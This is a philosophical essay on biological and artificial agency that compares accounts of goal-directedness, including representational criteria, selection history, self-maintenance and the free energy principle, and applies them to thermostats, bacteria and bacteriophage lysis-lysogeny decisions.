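The goal criterion classifies actions rather than animals, so the same rat can press a lever for the sake of food under one arrangement and from habit under another. A rat's presses tend to be more sensitive to devaluation of the food if pressing faster earns more of it, and less sensitive if food becomes available at irregular intervals however fast the rat presses.

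The instrumental criterion is more controversial. It resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, which a thermostat fails if someone connects it to an air conditioner. Okasha and several others think the criterion is too strict. An animal needs to learn about causes to reason "if I did this, I would get that", but it could act on a desire without this reasoning. For example, an animal might want food and go to where it believes the food is, but never be able to learn to get food by an unfamiliar action. It would fail the criterion even though a desire and a belief caused its behaviour.

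### Jays, plovers and spiders

Okasha instead suggests a looser standard, by which an animal's behaviour is goal-directed if it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that we can't feasibly explain it without appealing to beliefs and desires. He admits this is vague and thinks applying it will always take some judgement.

Two birds are good candidates for animals that represent their goals. When a predator approaches, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and draws the predator away from its young. It adjusts the display closely to the predator's position and movement. Carolyn Ristau, who studied the display, argued in 1991 that only a desire to lead the intruder away explains its precision and timing. To keep other birds from stealing their food, scrub jays delay storing it if another bird is watching and choose places that other birds can't see. In 2006, Clayton, Emery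 and Dickinson argued that explanations without beliefs, desires and memories don't account for this behavior.

People may claim that "no other explanation is feasible" only because nobody has thought of one yet. The Portia spider's detours look planned, but according to Louise Barrett, the spider only follows a rule about horizontal lines. If she is right, anyone who explained its route by a plan would miss how it finds its way. A plover might also follow a few simple rules, such as moving away from the nest while keeping the predator in sight.

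The rule about lines explains each of the spider's turns, but the spider must also continue the hunt after losing sight of its prey on the way. That may require a lasting state, such as a memory of where the prey was. If a spider chose the correct route when its prey was hidden and nothing in view favoured that route, the rule would not be enough to explain its choice. Even if the rule is enough, it shows only that the spider does not plan its route. The spider could still want the prey and use a simple rule to reach it, much as a driver who wants to get home may just follow the signs.

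### Unity of purpose

A system could represent many goals and still not be much of an agent if those goals worked against each other. It would lack what Okasha calls unity of purpose. A person has this unity if their goals mostly fit together and their actions tend to further those goals. Minor conflicts are normal, but if a person's goals conflict too much, we can no longer say what they are trying to achieve.

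Okasha applies the same idea to evolution. Biologists often treat an organism as if its goal were to reproduce and all its traits were means to that end. This makes sense only if the traits evolved because they contribute to the same end, and sometimes they did not. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry an X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y chromosome. This benefits the X chromosome but leaves the fly with far fewer working sperm. The liver fluke is a parasite that needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. It makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The rest of the time, the ant looks for food as usual, so it behaves as if it were pursuing two incompatible goals.

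We could avoid the conflict in the ant by saying that the climbing serves the fluke's goal and the foraging serves the ant's. That is a good reply when there are two organisms, but it doesn't work for the fly's X chromosome, which is part of the fly.

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that theories based on inner representations must require some unity of purpose, which they tend to leave out. Anyone who attributes goals by Dennett's method looks for a coherent pattern of behaviour, so the attribution already requires some unity. Realists, who treat each representation as a real inner state, have no such guarantee. One state might represent food and another social status, and neither state ensures that the system will balance them sensibly.

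His example is someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but doesn't want their friends to think less of them. Suppose they give up 3 units of status to gain 2 units of food, and a moment later give up 3 units of food to gain 2 units of status. Each choice may have been the best way to pursue whichever goal mattered most at the time, but together they leave the person with 1 unit less of both food and status. An agent can avoid this by giving the goals fairly stable weights, as the propositional model assumes.

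Shea treats agency as a matter of degree, and mechanisms for coherence as one dimension of it. These mechanisms matter more in more sophisticated systems, because a system with more ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour has more ways to undermine itself. A thermostat never undermines itself, but only because it has a single goal and nothing to balance it against, so its unity does little to make it an agent. A person at a buffet is often inconsistent but has mechanisms for weighing goals that the thermostat lacks.

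### Modelling the future

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, distinguish agents from other systems by whether they model the consequences of their own future actions. They rely on the free energy principle, a theory that describes living things as keeping down a quantity called free energy:

F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) || P(s | o, m)]

Here o is what the system senses, m is its model of the world, s is the hidden states of the world that cause its sensations, and Q(s) is its current estimate of those states. The first term, called surprisal, is large if the sensation is improbable under the model. The second term measures how far the system's estimate is from the best one it could make from the model and the sensation. This term is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal.

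Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.95 to feeling comfortable and 0.05 to feeling overheated. Using natural logarithms, the surprisal is about 0.05 for feeling comfortable and 3.0 for feeling overheated. An overheated animal can reduce its free energy by correcting its estimate to register that the day is hot. It can also move into the shade, which changes the sensation.

Reducing free energy doesn't by itself distinguish agents, because the theory can describe both a cooling cup of tea and evolution as doing so. Beni and Friston accept that both have a goal in a weak sense. But how fast the tea cools depends only on how much warmer it is than the room at that moment, and nothing in the cup anticipates what will happen next. Evolution also lacks foresight, and Mayr said in 1961 that historical processes cannot act purposefully.

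By contrast, someone who adds cold milk to her tea does so because of what she expects the milk to do. On this theory, she chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is its expected penalty minus the information she expects to gain from it. Suppose drinking the tea at once has an expected penalty of 3, because it might burn her tongue, and would give her 1 unit of information about its temperature. Waiting has an expected penalty of 1 and gives her no information, while a small sip has an expected penalty of 1 and gives her 1 unit. The totals are 2, 1 and 0, so she takes a sip.

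Beni and Friston conclude that people and other animals that anticipate the future have an advanced kind of agency. They say a single cell may lack it, though some biologists claim that cells have "knowledge" of their surroundings. Their criterion faces the same objection as Dickinson's instrumental criterion, since an animal might act on a desire without comparing possible futures. It is also unclear how literally they mean it. They say that sophisticated systems "look as if they" evaluate the consequences of different choices, and they warn against treating features of their mathematical models as features of the systems. If the description only has to be useful, their criterion is closer to Dennett's view than to one that requires a real inner model.

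### Rules that change

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look inside a system without asking what it represents. They sort systems into three classes by how they turn inputs into outputs. A Class I system only reacts to its present input. A Class II system also has a memory, but the rule it follows never changes. A Class III system changes its own rule in response to its past outputs:

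Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Iₜ is the input at time t, Rₜ is the output, Tₜ is the rule that turns input into output, and εₜ is random error. G determines how the rule changes after each output. Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. This condition seems to exclude Block's look-up table, because the table never changes.

They illustrate the classes with three simulated devices, each given a regular signal. A thermostat responds in the same way every time. A memristor, a circuit component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before, responds with a delay but repeats the same pattern each cycle. The third device is a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity according to its own recent activity. Its response drifts from one cycle to the next, which puts it in Class III. Since one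 adjustable circuit component can meet the condition, Kagan and colleagues are right not to treat the condition as sufficient.

Their treatment of thermostats is confusing because they put an ordinary on/off thermostat in Class I but list "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Their simulated thermostat switches between two settings on a timer, whatever its input, so it is not much like a real one. McCarthy's thermostat has a simple kind of memory, because when the room is between his two limits, whether the heat is on depends on which limit the temperature reached last.

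More seriously, the boundary between Class II and Class III depends on how we describe the system. If G never changes, we can count Tₜ as part of the system's memory. The system then follows one fixed rule for combining its input with its memory, which defines Class II. Kagan and colleagues describe the ordinary memristor this way, treating its changing resistance as a state rather than a change of rule. They reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, but their own classes seem to depend on a similar choice.

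### Testing a slime mould

Only Davidson's test requires words. Most of the others require just some control over what a system encounters, so a researcher could adapt them to a slime mould, which has no brain.

| Requirement | Possible experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A represented goal | Find an inner state that seems to specify where the mould should spread, and alter it | The mould spreads towards the new target |
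| Goal criterion | Let it connect to two foods, then make it encounter one of them elsewhere with a harmful chemical | It withdraws from that food before touching it again |
| Instrumental criterion | Reverse which of two movements leads to food | It learns to make the other movement |
| Unity of purpose | Vary how much bright light, which it avoids, it must cross to reach food | It balances light against food in a stable way |
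| Modelling consequences | Make a branch that finds nothing now the only way to a richer food later | After experience of this, it extends the branch before any trace of the food reaches it |
| A changing rule | Repeat the same stimulus many times | Its response changes because of its own earlier responses |

A harmful chemical might weaken the whole mould, so a researcher would need a comparison group that had encountered the chemical with the other food. If the mould withdrew only from the food that had become harmful, general weakness could not explain the withdrawal.

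The most direct experiment is to alter the inner state, because this tests whether the state causes the behaviour or only accompanies it. In Levin's experiments, flatworms whose electrical state had been altered regrew with two heads. The altered state may specify the shape to be regrown, or it may only trigger a different process of growth, as a stuck valve changes how a heating system behaves without setting a target temperature. The case for representation would be stronger if experimenters could produce many different shapes by varying the state, and if the worms corrected for disturbances while growing into each one.

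## Must the goal be the system's own?

A thermostat's setting matters to the person who lives in the house but doesn't seem to matter to the thermostat, which would hold the room at 15 degrees as readily as at 20 and is no worse off if the room freezes. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* calls the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derivative because designers fix them from outside. He calls the goals of organisms intrinsic because organisms determine their own, and he counts only systems with intrinsic goals as agents.

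An inner representation doesn't make a goal intrinsic, since a thermostat's dial represents a temperature that someone else chose. Philosophers of biology have mostly looked for what makes a goal intrinsic either in the system's past, where natural selection favoured some of its effects, or in its present activity, which keeps it in existence.

### A history of selection

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they thump, so only the pumping is a function. The definition separates functions from lucky benefits, such as a nose holding up glasses.

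Wright's definition covers artefacts too, since a thermostat is on the wall because it controls the heating. But it also covers things that nobody would say have a function. Christopher Boorse imagined a hose that leaks poisonous gas and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak continues because it knocks out the scientist, but that is not its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead tied biological functions to natural selection. On their theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past, called its selected effect.

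This theory explains how a part can fail to do its job. Garson's *Function and Teleology* gives the example of myelin, the sheath that helps nerves conduct signals efficiently and that malfunctions in multiple sclerosis. The damaged sheath still has its function because its history has not changed. The theory also doesn't require backwards causation, since only a trait's past effects explain its presence now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists backwards causation among Mayr's reasons why talk of purposes in biology remains controversial.

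Garson has elsewhere extended the theory to selection without reproduction. A growing brain forms more connections between nerve cells than it keeps, and may keep some because of what they do. If so, those connections have functions of their own, although they leave no offspring. This matters for learned behaviour, because an organism can learn to do things that none of its ancestors did.

We could get from functions to goals by saying that a goal is the system's own if selection favoured the system's behaviour for bringing that goal about. A thermostat's target comes from its owner's wishes, but natural selection has no wishes, so there is nobody else a bird's goals could belong to.

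### What plankton follow

But functions and goals can differ. Okasha points out that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers don't do anything. When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may still differ. Wright's example was freshwater plankton, which move up and down each day. He thought their goal was to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can check with lamps. He thought the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

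Okasha corrects the biology. Light is the main cue that the plankton follow, but the advantage of following it is probably something else that varies with light, such as avoiding predators. He agrees with Wright that a behaviour's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal. He is less convinced that it can be a later consequence of the goal. Suppose a behaviour b leads to a goal g, which leads to a consequence c:

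b → g → c

If c helped the plankton's ancestors to survive, then so did g, because g brought c about. Selection therefore favoured both, and our choice of which link in the causal chain to call the function is partly a matter of convention. We can always choose g, which makes the function and the goal the same.

The corrected example may be a chain of this kind. If the predators hunt by sight, dim light helps to cause the plankton's safety. Selection then favoured staying in dim light as well as avoiding predators, and we can't tell from history alone which of the two is the plankton's goal. We can tell from the lamps, because plankton that follow a lamp in a tank with no predators are responding to light. A defender of the selection account could therefore use history only to establish that the goal is the plankton's own, and behaviour to establish what the goal is.

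### A salmon with no past

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of him. Suppose lightning instead assembles a duplicate of a salmon. It swims upstream just as the original would, but selection has never favoured anything about it, so on the selection account its heart has no function and its swimming has no goal. Nagel would have disagreed, since he thought a system could have a goal whatever its history.

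Millikan accepted the conclusion even for a human duplicate, which on her view would have no beliefs or intentions. Defenders compare the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not be water, and likewise a perfect imitation of a goal need not be a goal. The comparison has a weakness, because water's composition explains what it does, so a liquid with a different composition would behave differently under some test. The two salmon are now alike in every respect, and the same facts explain why each leaps at a waterfall.

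Failure raises a similar problem, because if the duplicate's heart stops, the fish dies, and it seems odd to deny that anything has gone wrong. Garson's extension helps a little, because the duplicate could acquire functions once its brain began to keep some connections and lose others.

*Rethinking Functions* (2024) proposes a rival theory, in which a trait's function is its regular contribution to the organism's goals. The duplicate's heart then has a function from its first beat. But a theory based on present contributions has its own difficulty explaining failure, since a pneumonia pandemic might stop most lungs from supplying enough oxygen. *Rethinking Functions* answers that lungs keep their function because, if they did contribute to the organism's goals, they would do it by oxygenating the blood. Because the theory explains functions by goals such as survival, it can't also use functions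 to explain why those goals belong to the organism.

### Keeping oneself in existence

The self-maintenance account is meant to fill that gap. A living body constantly loses energy and material and has to replace them, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama say that the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and other organs depend on this for their own upkeep, just as the heart depends on them. They offer this as an alternative to explaining functions by selection history, since it requires only facts about how the body works now.

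Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), turn the idea into three conditions for being an agent. (Abel and colleagues, who took their list from this paper, counted adaptation as a fourth.)

To be an individual, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, pen, paper, computer and lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every boundary needed an observer to draw it, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress by producing its own membrane. This is also a reply to Abel and colleagues, who held that a system's boundary depends on an arbitrary choice by the observer.

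Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of its dealings with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues compare a person who dives off a cliff with one who falls. The two bodies move through the air in nearly the same way, but only the diver acts. Supplying the energy can't be the test, since it led Rosenblueth and colleagues to class a soaring bird as passive. The condition instead concerns who changes the terms of the interaction:

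dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and surroundings alike, since each changes in a way that depends on both. The last equation introduces the asymmetry. In it, p is the part of Q that the agent can alter, and Δp is the change it makes. When the diver's leg muscles push off, p changes from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls the diver down. An agent needs to make such changes repeatedly, but not all the time.

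Normativity requires the system to regulate its interactions by a standard that comes from the system itself and that it can fail to meet. If a cell fails to take in enough sugar, it falls apart, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
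| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the particular interaction. The person with the tremor is an agent when she picks up a cup, and a kitten that crawled towards its mother for warmth would presumably be one too. The thermostat fails because it doesn't make or repair its own parts, and because its continued existence doesn't depend on how cold the room gets.

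### Salmon that die, flames that don't eat

Many agents do things that destroy them. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. If a salmon's goals come from what keeps it in existence, the journey seems to work against them. The selection account can explain the journey, because only salmon that made it left descendants. A defender of self-maintenance could say that the lineage maintains itself through the death of each fish, but then the goal seems to belong to the lineage rather than to the salmon.

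Barandiaran and colleagues also allow norms that people acquire and that sustain a psychological or cultural form of life instead of a body. Barandiaran and Rama develop this idea with habits, which maintain themselves somewhat as a river does by deepening its bed. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a web of mutually supporting habits can have its own conditions for survival, and actions can be good or bad for it. A hunger striker may be acting on commitments from such a web and against the needs of her body. But if she starves to death, the web ends too. Defenders of the account must then either treat her success as a failure by her own standards or explain how a norm that arises from self-maintenance can require self-destruction.

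Another worry is that the account restricts goals to living things by definition. Barandiaran and colleagues say that agency is not restricted to organisms, and their conditions don't mention life. But the account needs some way to exclude a candle flame, which keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it. The usual answer is that a flame doesn't produce a network of parts that make and maintain one another, as a cell does. This is a principled distinction, but the only clear examples of such networks are alive. Anyone who doubts that goals require life will want a reason to think such a network matters, beyond the fact that requiring one excludes flames.

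Fulda also objects that a biologist could describe the physical processes by which a cell maintains itself without mentioning goals, so the goals in the self-maintenance account seem to explain nothing. He thinks goals are useful because they explain what very different mechanisms have in common. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle turns. An amoeba hunts smaller organisms in much the same way, although it follows chemicals and engulfs its prey. Fulda proposes to identify agents by this pattern of behaviour and then use the self-maintenance account to explain how a physical system can produce it. But the pattern also fits a guided missile, so the claim that the goal is intrinsic still depends on the self-maintenance account.

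### Bacteria swimming towards food

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical rises as it swims, it tumbles less often and so drifts towards the source, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Chemotaxis seems to give the bacterium a goal on either account, since selection probably favoured it and it helps the bacterium stay alive.

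The accounts may disagree about what the goal is. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (Desmond 2023) draws on a review by Keegstra and colleagues, which found that the chemicals that attract bacteria most are often not the ones that best help them grow. The amino acids aspartate and serine attract *E. coli* strongly but do little for its growth, though they are signs of places rich in nutrients. This is a clearer case than the plankton, because aspartate mostly accompanies the benefit rather than causing it. A researcher who put aspartate into otherwise empty water would presumably attract bacteria to a place that did them little good. An account based on behaviour makes aspartate the bacterium's goal, while accounts based on selection or self-maintenance make nutrients the goal.

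Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that a bacterium can be an agent without thinking. If agency required cognition, bacteria would have to be either mere automata or full-blown thinkers. Fulda rejects both options because bacteria adapt too well to be automata but lack a thinker's open-ended response to reasons. He defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that an environment offers, and thinks it comes in degrees. On this account, a system could have goals without the representations that Okasha requires. But his argument depends on a clear difference between adapting well and executing a rule, and many biologists doubt that there is one. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) describes their view that organisms are automata directed by their genes.

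Desmond takes that view seriously. He asks whether the whole bacterium causes its swimming or only a mechanism inside it that selection has shaped. Suppose a rule f gives the behaviour B for every combination of sensory inputs Γ:

B = f(Γ)

Selection could have built up such a rule one command at a time, by favouring bacteria that responded usefully to each kind of situation. It would then have fixed the bacterium's behaviour in advance, much as Block's programmers chose in advance what their machine would say. Desmond compares the bacterium to a robot lawnmower, whose movements we credit to its designer. The history that, on the selection account, makes the goal the bacterium's own thus becomes a reason to credit its behaviour to something else.

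Desmond instead looks for agency where inherited goals conflict and natural selection has not settled which takes priority. A gazelle that sees a lion coming can't both keep feeding and run. It hesitates, perhaps moves to get a better view, and then does one or the other. Desmond calls this deliberation, although it need not involve thought. In his view, the gazelle weighs the alternatives, unlike a rock that balances on a ledge until the wind tips it over.

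Bacteria face conflicts too. The receptor that draws *E. coli* towards the amino acid serine also drives it away from another, leucine, and a bacterium that receives opposing signals may pause. The receptors work in clusters, where the state of one can change the effect of others. Desmond leaves open whether the choice belongs to the individual bacterium, but he thinks there would be some reason to say so if the exact layout of the clusters differed from one bacterium to the next and selection did not fix it.

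Even a positive answer might not help Desmond. If the layout varies by chance, then the direction the bacterium swims is a matter of chance, and Desmond says that a random choice is not deliberation. He needs something between a rule fixed by natural selection and a random choice. A gazelle that gathers more information before it moves is a plausible example, but a bacterium that pauses is a weaker one.

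Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, argue that it is hard to isolate one component of an organism as the cause of what it does, because the organism constantly replaces its atoms and persists as a pattern of processes that sustain one another. A receptor only passes on a signal, whose effect depends on the state of the rest of the cell. This dependence can't be the whole case for crediting the organism rather than a part, because a lawnmower's sensor also does nothing without the battery and the motor. But a bacterium's parts maintain one another, unlike a lawnmower's. If that is the relevant difference, the case for crediting the whole bacterium rests on self-maintenance, regardless of how selection produced its receptors.

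### Goals without agency

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that earlier accounts conflate several things. They reject persistence and recovery from disturbance as a test of agency, because even a flame does both. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going, and goal-directed if it maintains the conditions for its own survival. It is an agent only if it also anticipates possible futures and changes how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly.

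On this theory a system could have goals of its own without being an agent. Beni and Friston also tied an advanced kind of agency to anticipation, and doubted that a single cell has it. The requirement is hard to apply, as the bacterium shows. When it swims towards aspartate, it responds to a sign of food it has not yet reached, which looks like anticipation. But if selection fixed the response, the bacterium may be no more capable of foresight than a thermostat whose owner has set it to come on before dawn.

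López-Díaz and Gershenson require the anticipation to come from within the system. They argue that a cell's structures wear out and regenerate at different speeds, and that an organisation that maintains itself this way already has a primitive kind of anticipation. If they are right, the requirement may exclude simpler chemical systems but few, if any, living cells. They intend the theory to be testable, but the signs of agency they propose are provisional.

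### Organisms, artefacts and organisations

For most organisms, the choice of account affects which goals they have more than whether they have any. A selection account gives the salmon the goal of spawning, even if spawning kills it, while a self-maintenance account gives it the goal of staying alive. A virus is a harder case because it relies on its host's machinery to build its parts.

Under Wright's definition, the thermostat has a function because people wanted warm rooms, so the goal remains theirs. On the self-maintenance account, it has no goal of its own. A robot that had to find its own electricity would come closer, since running out would stop it, but people would still have made its parts and chosen its tasks. To meet the three conditions, it would have to produce and repair itself, or at least sustain a network of behaviours that has its own conditions for survival. Neither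 account rules out an artefact that does this.

Organisations can also change under selection. Some firms survive in the market and others fail, and a firm may keep a sales routine because it worked, whether or not anyone intended it. Under Garson's extension, the routine could have a function without having offspring. An organisation also maintains itself in some ways, by replacing staff who leave, raising money for wages and deciding who counts as a member. It is debatable whether this is enough to make it an individual, because its members would survive its collapse, whereas an animal's cells die when the animal does.

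The American charity now known as the March of Dimes shows how an organisation's assigned goal can differ from one that might be its own. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio. When vaccines brought the disease under control, the charity turned to birth defects instead of closing. If it had existed only to carry out Roosevelt's goal, it would have had little reason to continue. Its survival may mean that it had acquired a goal of its own, or only that its staff wanted to keep doing useful work together.

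## Do viruses have goals?

A virus is a set of genes in a shell and can multiply only inside a living cell. When a biologist says that a virus "wants" to spread, "virus" could refer to any of three things with very different abilities.

The word "virus" can refer to three systems. The first is the particle outside a cell. It has no energy supply and drifts until it meets a cell or falls apart. If it touches a cell with the right surface molecule, it can attach and deliver its genes, but it can do little else. The second is the infected cell, where the virus's genes are active. This cell can respond to a lack of nutrients, damage and nearby chemicals, mostly using the host's machinery. The third is the lineage, meaning the virus and its copies over many generations. A lineage has no body and senses nothing, but its make-up changes as some variants leave more copies than others.

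The best evidence that viruses have goals comes from infected bacteria.

### Killing the host or lying dormant

Phage lambda is a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. An infection usually ends in one of two ways. In lysis, the cell makes new viruses until it bursts. In lysogeny, the viral DNA joins the bacterium's chromosome and lies dormant, and the bacterium copies it whenever it divides. The dormant virus may become active again, for example after damage to the host's DNA. Biologists speak of a "decision" between lysis and lysogeny, but the word need not mean any more here than it would for a thermostat.

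Lambda is more likely to go dormant if several phages infect the same cell. This makes sense for the phage, because a high ratio of phages to bacteria means few uninfected hosts are left. *Counting to two* (Harju, Guessous and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how a cell could respond to the number of phages without anything like a counter. The phage's genes produce one protein that promotes lysis and another that promotes dormancy. Whichever reaches its threshold first determines the outcome, within about five minutes of infection.

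Two phages make both proteins twice as fast as one. This can change which protein reaches its threshold first only because a host enzyme keeps breaking down the dormancy protein. In the model, the amount of the lysis protein grows with the square of time, while the amount of the dormancy protein soon grows only in proportion to time. Doubling the number of phages divides the lysis protein's time to its threshold by √2, or about 1.4, and the dormancy protein's time by 2. If the lysis protein would take 4 minutes and the dormancy protein 5 with one phage, they would take about 2.8 and 2.5 minutes with two, so the dormancy protein would reach its threshold first.

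The same enzyme makes the outcome depend on the host's condition. The number of phages needed for dormancy is proportional to the square of the enzyme's activity. If stress reduces that activity by 30 per cent, the number falls by about half (0.7² = 0.49), and a single phage may be enough.

The response is far from reliable, since the lambda phage goes dormant in 20 to 40 per cent of cells even when only one phage is present. Many biologists came to attribute this variation to random fluctuations, mainly because of computer simulations. Experiments on single cells have since traced part of it to differences between the cells, such as their size.

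Even one infected cell may contain several candidates for having a goal. Zeng, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making at a Subcellular Level Determines the Outcome of Bacteriophage Infection*, followed individual lambda phages and concluded that the outcome depends on decisions below the level of the cell. In their model, each phage in effect chooses between dormancy and lysis, and the cell survives only if every phage chooses dormancy. *Lysis‐lysogeny coexistence* reports that some cells burst even though the phage's DNA had joined the chromosome. Trinh, Székely and colleagues (2017), in *Cell fate decisions emerge as phages cooperate or compete inside their host*, found that lambda phages in one cell cooperate in becoming dormant but compete during lysis. If each phage's DNA follows its own course, the infected cell is less like one agent than like a small group of agents.

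### A chemical signal between viruses

Erez, Steinberger-Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Communication between viruses guides lysis-lysogeny decisions*, discovered a more surprising influence on dormancy while testing whether infected bacteria warn other bacteria. They infected *Bacillus subtilis* with four kinds of phage, waited three hours, and filtered out the bacteria and phages. They grew fresh bacteria in the remaining liquid and infected them with the same phage. The liquid made no difference for three of the phages, but with the fourth, phi3T, far fewer bacteria burst.

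The liquid lost its effect if the researchers treated it with an enzyme that digests proteins, or if the bacteria lacked a channel for importing short chains of amino acids. This suggested that the active ingredient was such a chain, called a peptide. The researchers searched the phage's genes and found a candidate six amino acids long, and a synthetic version had the same effect. An hour after infection, 48 per cent of the bacteria carried a dormant phage if the peptide was present, compared with 18 per cent without it.

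Erez and colleagues also worked out most of the mechanism. Early in an infection, the phage's genes produce the peptide and a receptor for it. The receptor switches on another gene, *aimX*, which prevents dormancy or promotes lysis. The peptide leaves the cell and builds up in the surroundings. After several rounds of infection, enough of it enters newly infected cells to detach the receptor from the phage's DNA. *aimX* activity then falls more than twentyfold, and dormancy becomes more likely. When the researchers started with one phage for every thousand bacteria, the peptide reached an effective concentration after two and a half to three hours.

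A high concentration of the peptide therefore indicates that many infections have happened recently and that uninfected hosts may be running out. A related phage, spBeta, has a peptide that differs in its first three amino acids. Neither phage responds to the other's peptide, so each responds only to infections by its own kind.

The phage responds to the peptide even when the peptide does not indicate a shortage of hosts. In some of the experiments there were ten bacteria for every phage, yet adding synthetic peptide still reduced the killing of bacteria. *E. coli* similarly swims towards aspartate whether or not there is food nearby.

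*Temperate phage evolve to integrate host stress and quorum signals* (Bruce, Manley and colleagues, 2026) tests how phages respond when damage to the host's DNA favours leaving but a high peptide concentration favours staying. The researchers used a strain of phi3T that makes no peptide of its own, so that they could control the concentration, and damaged the bacteria's DNA with a drug. The drug made dormant phages more likely to become active and kill their hosts, but adding enough peptide suppressed this response, and more of the stressed bacteria survived. The phages still responded to DNA damage when the researchers disabled the system behind the peptide response, and vice versa.

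Phi3T's behaviour therefore depends on both damage to the host and the peptide, roughly as we would expect if lysis and dormancy were two means to the same end. Neither response is certain, however. Even at the highest concentrations of peptide, only about half the bacteria in Erez and colleagues' experiment carried a dormant phage after an hour.

### Fitness as a utility function

Evolutionary biologists often go further and treat an organism as an agent whose goal is to maximise its fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring it leaves. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify this mathematically by showing when natural selection leads organisms to behave as if they were maximising something. Grafen, quoted by Okasha, describes an organism's evolved features as an "instrument" that it uses "in pursuit of a maximand", the quantity to be maximised. Selection can have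 this effect because variants that leave more descendants become more common. After long selection in steady conditions, we should therefore mostly find variants that no available rival would out-reproduce.

Okasha warns against reading such statements as claims about what causes the behaviour. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because of their hormones. A biologist may say that the bees want the queen's offspring to be reared instead, but a bee's nervous system is too simple for that to be literally true. The biologist is explaining why egg-eating evolved.

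He still thinks the practice is informative. A function belongs to a single trait, whereas saying that the bee wants something implies that the whole organism has unity of purpose. When an organism has that unity, the description captures a real pattern that a list of functions would miss.

Bruce and colleagues put a figure of this kind into their model of phages. The reproductive value of a phage is its expected contribution to the future virus population. If *B* is the number of particles a bursting cell releases, selection favours lysis when:

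*B* × (value of one free particle) > value of one dormant phage

Suppose a bursting cell releases 10 particles and a dormant phage is worth 1. If uninfected hosts are scarce, each free particle may be worth only 0.05, so the ten are worth 0.5 and dormancy is better. If hosts are plentiful, each particle may be worth 0.3, so the ten are worth 3 and bursting the cell is better.

These values serve as utilities, but a virus does not have to contain them. They depend on the fate of the phage's descendants, and the phage needs only a response that has tended to match them in the past. Bruce and colleagues compared only the general pattern of their predictions with experiments. They say a direct quantitative test is not yet possible, partly because nobody knows how much peptide the phages produce or how long it lasts. They also have not tested their prediction that the response to the peptide would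 not evolve in a stable environment.

### Hedging against bad seasons

If fitness is the virus's utility, we still have to decide whose fitness counts and over what period. Suppose an active virus leaves 10 copies in a good season and none in a bad one, while a dormant virus leaves 1 in either. Good and bad seasons are equally likely, and nothing indicates which is coming.

Let *x* be the share of the lineage that goes dormant each season. The lineage multiplies by 10(1 − *x*) + *x* = 10 − 9*x* in a good season and by *x* in a bad one. In the long run about half the seasons are good, so the typical growth per season is the square root of the product:

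√(*x*(10 − 9*x*))

This is greatest when the slope of 10*x* − 9*x*², which is 10 − 18*x*, equals zero, at *x* = 5/9. The lineage then multiplies by 5 in good seasons and by 5/9 in bad ones, which gives a growth factor of √(25/9), or about 1.67, per season.

| Share dormant | Good season | Bad season | Average for one season | Long-run growth per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
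| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.95 |
| 5/9 | 5 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

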